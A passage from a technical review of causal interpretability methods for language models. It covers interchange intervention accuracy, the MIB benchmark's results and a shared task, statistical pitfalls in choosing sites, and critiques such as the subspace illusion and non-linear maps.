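For q = 0.9 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.021, so a measured score between about 0.86 and 0.94 would be unsurprising. Pairs that share an input are not independent, so n overstates the amount of evidence. The adder's test set has 1,664 pairs but only 64 bases. At an accuracy of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.007 if all the pairs were independent, and 0.038 if the 26 pairs for each base always passed or failed together. The actual standard error is somewhere in between.

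Two sites are easier to compare when they are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs that one passes and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. Suppose one site passes 180 of 200 pairs and another passes 186. If the second passes 10 pairs that the first fails, and the first passes 4 that the second fails, the difference in pass rate is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.019. If the scores came from separate test sets, the standard error would be about 0.028. Papers rarely publish results for each pair, so readers usually can't make this calculation.

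The pointer scores of PLOT with principal components had a standard deviation of 0.110 between runs. According to the formula, sampling error with 200 test pairs would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Most of the variation must therefore come from the search, which sometimes finds a good handle and sometimes doesn't, so a larger test set would not make the method more reliable.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

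When an experimenter uses the same pairs to pick the best site and to report its score, sampling error makes the reported score too high on average. Suppose all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B had a true accuracy of 0.9. On 200 pairs, some layers would score above 0.9 by luck. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.94, which is 0.04 too high. Chang and colleagues tried 704 plain-coordinate handles for each variable. With that many equally good candidates, the highest score would be about 0.06 too high. Using five times as many pairs would roughly halve both overestimates.

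Real errors are correlated because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, many handles are near copies of one another, and an awkward prompt may fail at every site. If the errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the excess for 26 layers would fall from 0.04 to about 0.02. The excess also shrinks when one site is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which site scores highest.

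Chang and colleagues use different pairs for fitting, calibration and testing to remove the bias from the chosen site's test score, though its calibration score is still too high. If the calibration set is small, noise may also lead the experimenter to choose a worse site, and the test score can't correct that choice.

The fit and test sets must also differ in content. If the same question appeared in both with different sources, a rotation could succeed by exploiting something peculiar to that question. No two of Chang and colleagues' multiple-choice sets share a base question. For the adder, they divided the 256 bases into groups of 128, 64 and 64. This separation is weaker because flipping one digit of a base often produces a sum from another group, so a test base can also appear as a source during fitting.

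A dataset can be too small to split into three useful sets, as with MIB's 210 public multiple-choice examples. An experimenter could then choose the site on one half of the held-out pairs and score it on the other, swap the halves and repeat, and average the two scores. If the two halves yield different sites, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any single site.

### Best layer, average layer or a curve

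Mueller and colleagues report each method's average IIA across layers and its IIA at the best layer. The two scores differed widely for full-vector swaps of the answer letter.

The best-layer score suits someone who needs only one working site, because failures at other sites don't matter to them. It is also the score most exposed to selection bias. Mueller and colleagues' description of the score doesn't mention separate data for choosing the best layer or token position. If they chose it using the same pairs they scored it on, the best-layer figures are slightly too high, especially where several layers nearly tie.

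Averaging over layers avoids that choice, but the average partly measures how many layers carry the variable. Suppose one method isolates a variable perfectly at the five layers that carry it and scores 0 at the other 21, while another scores 0.5 at every layer. The first method has a higher best-layer score (1.0 against 0.5) but a lower average (0.19 against 0.5), even though no method could do better if the variable exists at only five layers. The average also changes if the experimenter leaves out some early layers, and it depends on the mix of pairs. If half the pairs were invariant and the first method did nothing at the 21 layers without the variable, its average would rise from 0.19 to 0.60.

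Neither number depends on the site's size. Mueller and colleagues say that MIB favours methods that recover causal pathways or variables "precisely and concisely", but in the tests of causal variables only a limit on the number of dimensions encourages small sites. A limit does little to favour smaller sites among those that meet it. Chang and colleagues capped handles at 1,152 dimensions and chose the candidate with the highest calibration IIA, so a site with hundreds more dimensions than another could be chosen because it passed one more pair. In the run for which they list sizes, PLOT's plain-coordinate handle for the answer letter used 1,024 dimensions.

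A curve of IIA against site size would show how much those extra dimensions raise accuracy and which methods reach high accuracy with few directions. It would also let readers compare methods at equal size. In the adder run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the handles for the three carries used 1, 2 and 1 principal components, or 8, 16 and 8 plain coordinates, while DAS used 2, 8 and 4 directions. The hidden state has only 16 numbers, so the plain-coordinate handle for the second carry covered the whole state, including the digit that the network reads from it. Over five runs, DAS averaged 0.991 and the principal-component handles averaged 0.936, but these scores come from sites of different sizes, so they don't show which method would do better with two directions each.

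Reducing the curve to a single number, the area under it, requires choosing a scale for the horizontal axis. If the axis runs evenly from 0 to Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, sites of up to 32 dimensions take up 1.4% of it, and a method that excels at small sites gains almost no area. If each doubling of size gets equal width, sizes from 1 to 32 take up about 45%. MIB uses this kind of area to score circuits, averaging performance over circuit sizes.

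How a paper combines the scores for different variables matters for the same reason. Chang and colleagues average the pointer and letter scores, which puts PLOT with principal components 0.035 behind full DAS. Reporting the lower of the two scores would be equally reasonable, because a causal model needs both variables. By that measure, PLOT scores 0.764 and DAS scores 0.870, a gap about three times as large.

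## Comparing methods across tasks and model sizes

Most comparisons so far come from papers that test their own method on one to three tasks. Researchers need to test methods on several tasks and models, with the same data and scoring rules, to find out whether one is better in general. Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark for this purpose. One of its two tracks scores circuits and supplied the edge rankings above. The other scores interchange interventions on causal variables.

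### What MIB holds constant

The causal-variable track covers five tasks:

| Task | Causal variables | Training items | Public test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Position and identity of the repeated name | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-digit addition | Carry from the units column | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| Four-option questions about colours | Answer pointer, answer token | 110 | 50 |
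| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), easy subset of school science questions | Answer pointer, answer token | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| RAVEL, facts about cities | Continent, country, language | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The four models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A cell is one combination of task, model and variable, such as the answer pointer in Gemma on the colour questions. The track has 26 cells, and Mueller and colleagues published baseline scores for 20 of them. The other six are IOI cells in the three larger models, where nobody had yet identified the relevant attention heads.

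Each prompt comes with fixed source prompts, because the choice of sources can determine the result. Mueller and colleagues first tested for the carry in Llama using sources that differ from the base only in whether there is a carry. DAS seemed to find the variable at the last token in the middle layers. It failed completely with randomly chosen sources. The site probably held the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the first kind of source. If one method had used the first kind and another had used random sources, the comparison would have been meaningless.

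MIB also has private test sets, so that nobody can tune a method to the prompts used to score it. Participants upload their trained featurizer and the code that picks the token positions, and the organisers run the swaps.

### The baseline results by cell

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Mask" means a learned mask over plain coordinates, principal components (PCA) or SAE features. The "no change" column gives the score of an intervention that does nothing. The mix of sources in each task determines this score.

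| Cell | No change | DAS | Mask, plain | Mask, PCA | Mask, SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, pointer, Qwen | 33 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Colours, pointer, Gemma | 33 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colours, pointer, Llama | 33 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colours, token, Qwen | 0 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
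| Colours, token, Gemma | 0 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colours, token, Llama | 0 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC, pointer, Gemma | 33 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, pointer, Llama | 33 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, token, Gemma | 0 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC, token, Llama | 0 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
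| Addition, carry, Gemma | 25 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry, Llama | 25 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL, continent, Gemma | 50 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, continent, Llama | 50 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country, Gemma | 50 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
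| RAVEL, country, Llama | 50 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language, Gemma | 50 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL, language, Llama | 50 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest layer average in 17 of these 18 cells. At the best layer, it scores highest in 11 cells and ties for highest in two. Four of the five cells where it falls short are on the answer token, where swapping the full vector at a late layer succeeds almost automatically. The fifth is the carry in Gemma, where no method scores far above the score with no intervention. Mueller and colleagues think the two models differ on this task because Gemma splits numbers into digits while Llama keeps each number as a single token.

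A mask over sparse autoencoder (SAE) features has a lower layer average than a mask over plain coordinates in all 16 cells that have both, by about seven points overall. At the best layer, SAE features score higher in three cells, by one point each. On the benchmark's project page, Mueller and colleagues write that SAEs are sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. For example, they reach 99 on Llama's answer token and 65 on its answer pointer. The gap to plain coordinates is smallest on RAVEL, at about three points, but half the pairs there require no change, which leaves less room for methods to differ.

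The two IOI cells in GPT-2 have a different score. Their causal model predicts a number, the difference between the logits of the two names:

```
logit difference  =  0.048  +  2.005 × position signal  +  0.768 × token signal
```

Each signal is 1 if the swap leaves that variable unchanged and −1 if the swap reverses it. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. DAS gets 2.20 for position and 2.08 for token, while the best assignment of whole heads gets 2.45 and 2.82. An error of 2.08 means predictions are typically off by about 1.4 logits, and reversing the token signal changes the prediction by only 1.5. The token scores are therefore weak evidence that any method isolates that variable.

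### The 2025 shared task

One team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task, with two variants of DAS. The larger variant adds a small network that mixes the features x during training:

```
h   =  GeLU( W_u x )
x̂   =  tanh( W_d h )
```

GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions, and W_u and W_d are learned matrices. The simpler variant, which the team calls orthogonal, keeps the tanh and drops the rest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these scores, again with the best layer in brackets:

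| Cell | DAS | Tanh only | Network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL, language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Colours, pointer, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Colours, token, Llama | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Colours, pointer, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Colours, token, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
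| Addition, carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on RAVEL are large, up to 15 points for the country at the best layer. They are small on the colour questions, and there are none on the carry, the variable where Mueller and colleagues most hoped a non-linear method would help. Adding the extra network to tanh makes almost no difference.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement on RAVEL comes from the non-linearity. Mueller and colleagues did not tune their baselines' training settings thoroughly, so a better-tuned DAS might close part of the gap. The DAS scores also come from the original MIB paper, so if the organisers scored the new entries on private prompts, the two sets of results may come from different prompts. A difference in prompts could account for two or three points on the colour questions but is unlikely to account for 15 on RAVEL. The organisers want more controls,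 because a flexible featurizer might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

The leaderboard stayed open to new methods after the shared task. For causal variables, it averages scores over layers, token positions and kinds of source prompt. A separate ranking uses each method's best layer. Readers can filter by task or model, and the site recomputes the averages. This matters because many entries cover only some combinations of task and model.

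### Small models take easier tests

An interchange experiment needs a model that can do the task, since there is little point in looking for an algorithm behind wrong answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* sets the minimum accuracy at 75%. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model may generate any token.

| Model | IOI | Colours | ARC, easy | Addition | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
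| GPT-2 small | 92 | 6 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 73 | 37 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83 | 100 | 79 | 65 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71 | 92 | 93 | 96 | 66.5 |

GPT-2 qualifies only for IOI, and Qwen only for IOI and the colour questions. Llama and Gemma are also tested on the harder tasks. The benchmark applies the threshold loosely, since seven of the 18 cells scored by IIA fall below it: all six RAVEL cells and the carry in Gemma.

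As a result, averaging over each model's cells gives a misleading comparison of model sizes. The best-layer score of DAS averages 97.5 in Qwen, 78.6 in Gemma and 82.0 in Llama. These averages don't show that variables are easier to isolate in Qwen, the smallest of the three, because its two cells are both on the colour questions, while the other two averages also include RAVEL and addition. On the colour questions alone, the averages are 97.5, 95.0 and 95.5. GPT-2 can't be included in the comparison because its only two cells use squared error.

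Even the colour questions are not quite the same test for each model. MIB discards a prompt if the model gets the base or any of its sources wrong, so a weaker model is tested on a narrower selection of prompts that are easy for it. When the options have random letters, Qwen answers 52% correctly, compared with 70% for Gemma and 90% for Llama. Of the 50 public test prompts, at most 26 can therefore remain for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 45 for Llama.

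A cleaner comparison would use several sizes of one model family with a shared tokenizer and training data, such as Pythia. Qwen, Gemma and Llama come from three companies and differ in much more than size. The smallest model would still have to solve the task, which again limits the choice of tasks.

### The same subspace size means different things

Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions for the answer pointer and the carry in every model. As a share of the residual stream, this is very different in small and large models:

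| Model | Layers | Width | 16 dimensions as a share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.4% |

A random 16-dimensional subspace captures about five times as much of a typical vector in GPT-2 as in Llama. If DAS scored higher in GPT-2, part of the difference could come from this larger share.

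For other variables, the benchmark fixes the subspace's share of the model's width. The share is half for the answer token (1,152 dimensions in Gemma and 2,048 in Llama) and an eighth for the RAVEL attributes (288 and 512). This gives a random subspace the same chance of working in both models, but a half-width subspace has 8.4 million trainable parameters in Llama, the larger model, compared with 2.7 million in Gemma.

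Neither a fixed number of dimensions nor a fixed share of them is obviously the right rule for comparing model sizes. The answer pointer has four possible values, and a network might represent it with the same few directions whether the vector has 768 numbers or 4,096. In that case a fixed number is the natural choice, since a fixed share would include unnecessary dimensions in the larger model. Experimenters comparing model sizes should try both rules and check whether the conclusion holds under each.

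Picking the best site also favours larger models, because they have more layers to choose from. With two token positions per layer, a 12-layer model has 24 sites and a 32-layer model has 64. Suppose every site had a true accuracy of 0.8 and the experimenter tested each one on 50 prompts, with independent errors. The best of 24 sites would score about 0.91 on average and the best of 64 about 0.93, through selection bias alone. Several of the differences between methods in the tables are no larger than this two-point gap.

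### Unequal training

RAVEL has about 900 times as many training items as the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues did not use all of them, but training still differed a lot between cells. Dividing the number of pairs by the batch size gives the approximate number of times DAS adjusted its directions:

| Task and model | Pairs seen, counting repeats | Batch size | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
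| Colours, all models | 2,400 | 64 | 38 |
| Addition, both models | 30,000 | 256 | 117 |
| RAVEL, Llama | 30,000 | 128 | 234 |
| ARC, Gemma | 18,000 | 48 | 375 |
| ARC, Llama | 9,000 | 16 | 563 |
| RAVEL, Gemma | 30,000 | 32 | 938 |

On RAVEL, Gemma got four times as many adjustments as Llama, and on ARC it got fewer adjustments but twice as many pairs. The learning rate was 0.01 in all four cases. If DAS does better in Gemma than in Llama on some task, the reason could be the model, the batch size or the number of passes through the data.

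The small dataset also affects methods unequally. For Llama's answer token on the colour questions, DAS fit 8.4 million parameters to about 300 distinct pairs, while a mask over plain coordinates fit only 4,096. DAS still did very well there, but the mask over principal components did not.

Small test sets also make small differences in score weak evidence. Both shared-task variants raised the answer-token score in Qwen from 95 to 98. If 26 prompts remain and each has three sources, that means only about two more of the 78 pairs passed. On ARC, the same three-point gain would mean many more pairs passed, which would be much stronger evidence.

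Memory limits which models a team can test a method on, and so which cells of the results table it can fill. Llama's weights alone take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so someone whose graphics card has less memory can't run the model without compressing it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* notes that empty cells in the circuit track may reflect a team's hardware or a deadline rather than how much compute the method needs, and that nobody compared the methods' running times. The largest model is the most likely to be missing, so the empty cells are not a random sample.

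### A submission that covers 12 of 26 cells

*PLOT-DAS*, an individual's unrefereed submission to MIB, combines these problems. It uses optimal transport to pick several layers for each cell, then one or two token positions in each of those layers, and trains DAS only there. The submitter had a machine with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and entered 12 of the 26 cells, omitting all ten Llama cells and the IOI cells for Qwen and Gemma.

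The submitter puts the full DAS sweep at 72 sites per cell, which would be three token positions at each of 24 layers, but trained at only two to six per cell. Over the ten cells with an IIA, that is 34 sites instead of 720. The submitter also reports that the scores are within seed variance of DAS on 5 of 11 such cells, meaning they differ from DAS scores no more than DAS runs with different random starts differ from each other. The published list has only ten such cells and does not mark which five these are.

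The table compares the submitter's own scores on the public test sets with the MIB baselines, all in percent. The last column shows the score of full-vector swaps at their best layer.

| Cell | Sites trained | Submission | DAS, best layer | DAS, layer average | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, pointer, Qwen | 5 | 100.0 | 100 | 78 | 99 |
| Colours, token, Qwen | 3 | 84.9 | 95 | 86 | 99 |
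| Colours, pointer, Gemma | 4 | 95.5 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Colours, token, Gemma | 4 | 90.8 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| ARC, pointer, Gemma | 6 | 88.4 | 88 | 76 | 74 |
| ARC, token, Gemma | 4 | 99.9 | 94 | 88 | 100 |
| Addition, carry, Gemma | 2 | 44.8 | 35 | 31 | 35 |
| RAVEL, continent, Gemma | 2 | 85.6 | 85 | 75 | 62 |
| RAVEL, country, Gemma | 2 | 61.5 | 67 | 57 | 57 |
| RAVEL, language, Gemma | 2 | 62.9 | 70 | 62 | 56 |

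The submission's 99.9 for the answer token on ARC came from a full-vector swap, not from any of its trained rotations. MIB's evaluation code scores every token position in the layers a submission selects, and it swaps the full vector wherever the submission supplies no featurizer. One of the selected layers was Gemma's last, so the code also tested a full-vector swap at the final token, a position the method had not picked. That swap copies the source's answer. The trained rotations scored between 4 and 79. The submitter discloses all this and correctly points out that the score is valid under the benchmark's rules, but the score is not evidence that the method chooses sites well.

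Replacing the 99.9 with 79 lowers the submission's average over the ten cells from 81.4 to 79.3. DAS averages 82.4 at its best layers, and full-vector swaps average 75.9.

The scores may also be too high because the submitter appears to take the best site separately for each kind of source prompt and then average the results. Suppose one site scores 90 on the first kind and 50 on the second, and another scores 50 and 90. Taking the best site for each kind gives an average of 90, but an experimenter testing a hypothesis about one location needs the average for a single site, which is 70.

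The layer average of DAS is the expected score from training at one random layer and keeping the best token position there, so it roughly estimates what choosing a layer at random would achieve. The method beats this average by the most on the answer pointer, by 12 to 22 points, though some of that gain may come from keeping the best of four to six sites. On the answer token, it scores below the average in all three cells if the untrained default is excluded. In RAVEL, it beats the average by only 4.5 points for country and one point for language, even though its score is the better of two trained sites.

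The submission did much worse than DAS on the two IOI cells, with squared errors of 5.16 for the token and 16.0 for the position, compared with 2.08 and 2.20 for DAS. An error of 16.0 means that predictions typically miss by 4 logits, as much as the whole effect of reversing the position signal. Every combination of whole heads that Mueller and colleagues list for this variable has a lower error, the highest being 12.03. The submitter attributes the problem to the design of the effect signatures for this task.

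The submission shows that a few well-chosen sites can replace a full sweep for some variables, especially the answer pointer. The Llama cells are empty, so I can't tell whether this holds in larger models.

### How missing cells change a ranking

Tasks differ so much in difficulty that an average depends heavily on which cells it includes. Masks over principal components and masks over SAE features have almost the same layer average over the 16 cells that both entered. Dropping either set of multiple-choice questions puts one of them clearly ahead:

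| Cells averaged | Mask, PCA | Mask, SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| 12, without ARC | 51.6 | 55.6 |
| 12, without the colour questions | 57.5 | 54.8 |

A researcher who had time for only 12 cells could have reported either ranking without making a mistake.

Methods are harder to compare when their averages cover different cells. In the shared task, the variant with tanh alone averages 74.5 over six cells, and the variant with the extra network averages 81.6 over seven. Most of this gap comes from the carry, which only the first average includes, and from Llama's colour questions, which only the second includes. On the five cells they share, the variants average 78.8 and 79.0.

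A leaderboard that averages whatever results each method has submitted would reward leaving out hard tasks, and can even rank a worse method first. At the best layer, DAS averages 82.2 over the 18 cells and a mask over plain coordinates averages 78.2. Without RAVEL, the mask's average would be 84.3, above DAS's 82.2, even though DAS averages 86.8 on the same 12 cells.

### What a fair comparison would fix

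The simplest remedy is to compare methods only on cells where every method has a score, and to report the scores by cell. For a claim about model size, the tasks must also be the same for every model. In MIB's published results, only the colour questions allow such a comparison across three sizes, though Gemma and Llama have eight cells in common.

The search budget should be the same too. It includes the number of sites trained, pairs seen and settings tried, and everything used to choose the sites, such as the runs for effect signatures. DAS trained at five selected sites should be compared with DAS trained the same way at five random sites, and the selection method is worth using only if it does better. Readers also need to know if a method needs far more memory than the others, since that determines whether they can use it.

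The size of the site could be a fixed share of the model's width. Sixteen dimensions in Gemma is 1/144 of the width, which corresponds to about 5 dimensions in GPT-2, 6 in Qwen and 28 in Llama. But a variable may need the same number of directions regardless of width, so a second run with 16 dimensions in every model would show whether scaling the site with width changes the results.

Finally, each cell needs reference scores. MIB already supplies one, the full-vector swap, and it changes how the results for the answer pointer look on the colour questions:

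| Model | Full vector, best layer | DAS, best layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 93 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68 | 91 | 23 |

DAS's raw score falls as models get larger, but its improvement over a full-vector swap grows. In Qwen, DAS could add almost nothing to the full-vector swap, because at the best layer the whole vector already behaves like the pointer.

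MIB's published results don't include a random reference. One such reference would train at randomly chosen sites, as above, to measure what the choice of site contributes. Another would keep the chosen layer and position but swap a random subspace of the same size, to measure what the trained directions contribute. The second takes very little compute because it needs no training, and it would show how much of a difference between a small model and a large one is explained by the share of the model's width that the subspace takes up.

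## What a high score does and does not show about a site

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on good test pairs supports the claim that overwriting these coordinates makes the network output what the causal model predicts. Researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that the network itself uses those coordinates to hold the variable. Several papers describe cases where the first claim is true but the second is false or doubtful.

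### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from what a swap along a single direction needs in order to work. The direction must have different values in the base and the source, or there is nothing to copy. Moving along it must also be able to change the output. A direction that carries the variable has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated parts. Call a direction disconnected if moving along it never affects the output, and dormant if it could affect the output but has about the same value on every input. If the disconnected direction happens to differ between base and source, the combination

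```
v  =  ( v_disconnected + v_dormant ) / √2
```

has both properties. The swap picks up the difference along the disconnected part and adds half of it to the dormant part, where later layers respond to it.

Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. An input x produces three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5. Swapping along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both swaps have an IIA of 100% on any set of pairs, but the second swap leaves the third unit at its base value and changes the output through the second unit, which is 0 in every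 normal run.

Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected dimensions, along which changes to the hidden values don't affect the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each block expands its input to 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix then maps these to the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name-completion task (IOI). Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the final token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that block's hidden values and another in the residual stream after the layer. They then split each direction into a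 connected and a disconnected part and swapped along each part separately. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so they counted a direction there as disconnected if the three main name-reading heads do not respond to it. In the table, a 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names are equally likely.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block, drop | Feed-forward block, IIA | Residual stream, drop | Residual stream, IIA |
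|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Full vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Without the disconnected part, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, but the feed-forward direction loses most of its own. Swapping the whole feed-forward block pushes the output slightly the wrong way. Overfitting to the training prompts can't explain this, because the test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A direction trained on a version of the block with random weights reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction when its effect was added to the real block's output. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the block sits in the network and not on anything it learned.

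Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feed-forward block that lies between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The block receives the variable through the residual stream, so some of its hidden directions will change with the variable. Its output matrix can also write to the direction that the later component reads. This may explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that causal tracing doesn't identify. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME's edits with a one-dimensional intervention on the block's hidden values. That intervention had almost no effect once they removed its disconnected part.

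### Is it really an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* accepts the algebra but rejects the word "illusion". It mainly argues that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the unit that carries the input as illusory.

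This counterexample depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping the subspace that the connected part spans, which requires that rescaling. The output is then 5, so nothing is lost, contrary to a footnote in the reply that says rescaling would increase the loss. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a linear network with one output has only one connected direction. Both directions give the same result here, so passing the test is weak evidence that a direction is faithful.

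The reply also questions the size of the effect. An IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 91% of the prompts right, looks more like a failure to find the variable than a misleading success. The logit difference can make a tiny effect look large. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway is significant, and three of them together would change the answer. With 100 trained directions in the block instead of one, the logit difference fell by 62% and the IIA was 13%, so an experimenter who selected sites by IIA still wouldn't have chosen this block.

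In their second task, recalling facts about landmarks and other subjects, swaps did change the answer. These were the clearest changes in output, but this was the weaker of the two experiments because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. According to the reply, such a direction fits a trivial causal model, "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

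The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the network's own mechanism. The feed-forward block might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out, and the swap would then only separate them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation in every such block would be surprising and because random weights give the same result. They also acknowledge that in the three-unit network, rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the carrier and makes the other directions the disconnected and dormant ones. Calling one direction real therefore assumes that the boundaries between units, or at least between components such as heads and feed-forward blocks, are meaningful.

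In practice the two sides mostly agree about where to look. The reply's experiments gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues recommend training in the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution at that position passes through it. Training there reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the trained residual-stream direction lowered the logit difference by more than swapping the whole vector did. The rest of the vector may contain something that opposes the change, or training may have found an effect larger than the variable normally has.

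### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS re-expresses an activation vector by rotating it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and dropping that restriction has a drastic consequence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network, a one-to-one map exists under which every interchange intervention succeeds, given five assumptions:

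1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
4. The order of the network's layers can match the order of the causal model's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The three-digit adder shows roughly why this works. By the second assumption, a hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can store the value of P in one group of coordinates and a label for the whole input in another. Swapping P = 9 into the base (1, 2, 3) then gives the label (1, 2, 3) together with the value 9. No real input produces that combination, so the map can translate it back into any hidden state. By the third assumption, one such state makes the network output 12. The same method works for b + c, or for a quantity that the network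 never computes, because the map has become a lookup table that contains the causal model.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding, and the third may fail in some models with large vocabularies. The fifth was not needed in the experiments. Sutter and colleagues used reversible networks as maps because their computation can be undone exactly. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the scores could not have helped an experimenter choose among them. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored above 80%.

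A further experiment used IOI on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, with the order of the names as the causal variable. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA before then. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

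Even when a map provably exists, training may not find it, and it may not work on new inputs. IIA was low when the test prompts used names that didn't appear in training. But the maps did work on new prompts with names from training, so an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the failure.

For the causal model that stores only the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the reversible network being too small, since the object's identity seems to be present in the hidden states. A low score from a flexible map is therefore also hard to interpret.

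The theorem makes it hard to interpret the gains of the non-linear featurizers that beat DAS on city facts in the shared task without knowing how the same featurizers score on a network that lacks the variable. It doesn't show that the gains are spurious, because a single tanh is far less flexible than a ten-layer reversible network. HyperDAS raises a similar problem, because its hypernetwork can adapt the intervention to each pair of prompts.

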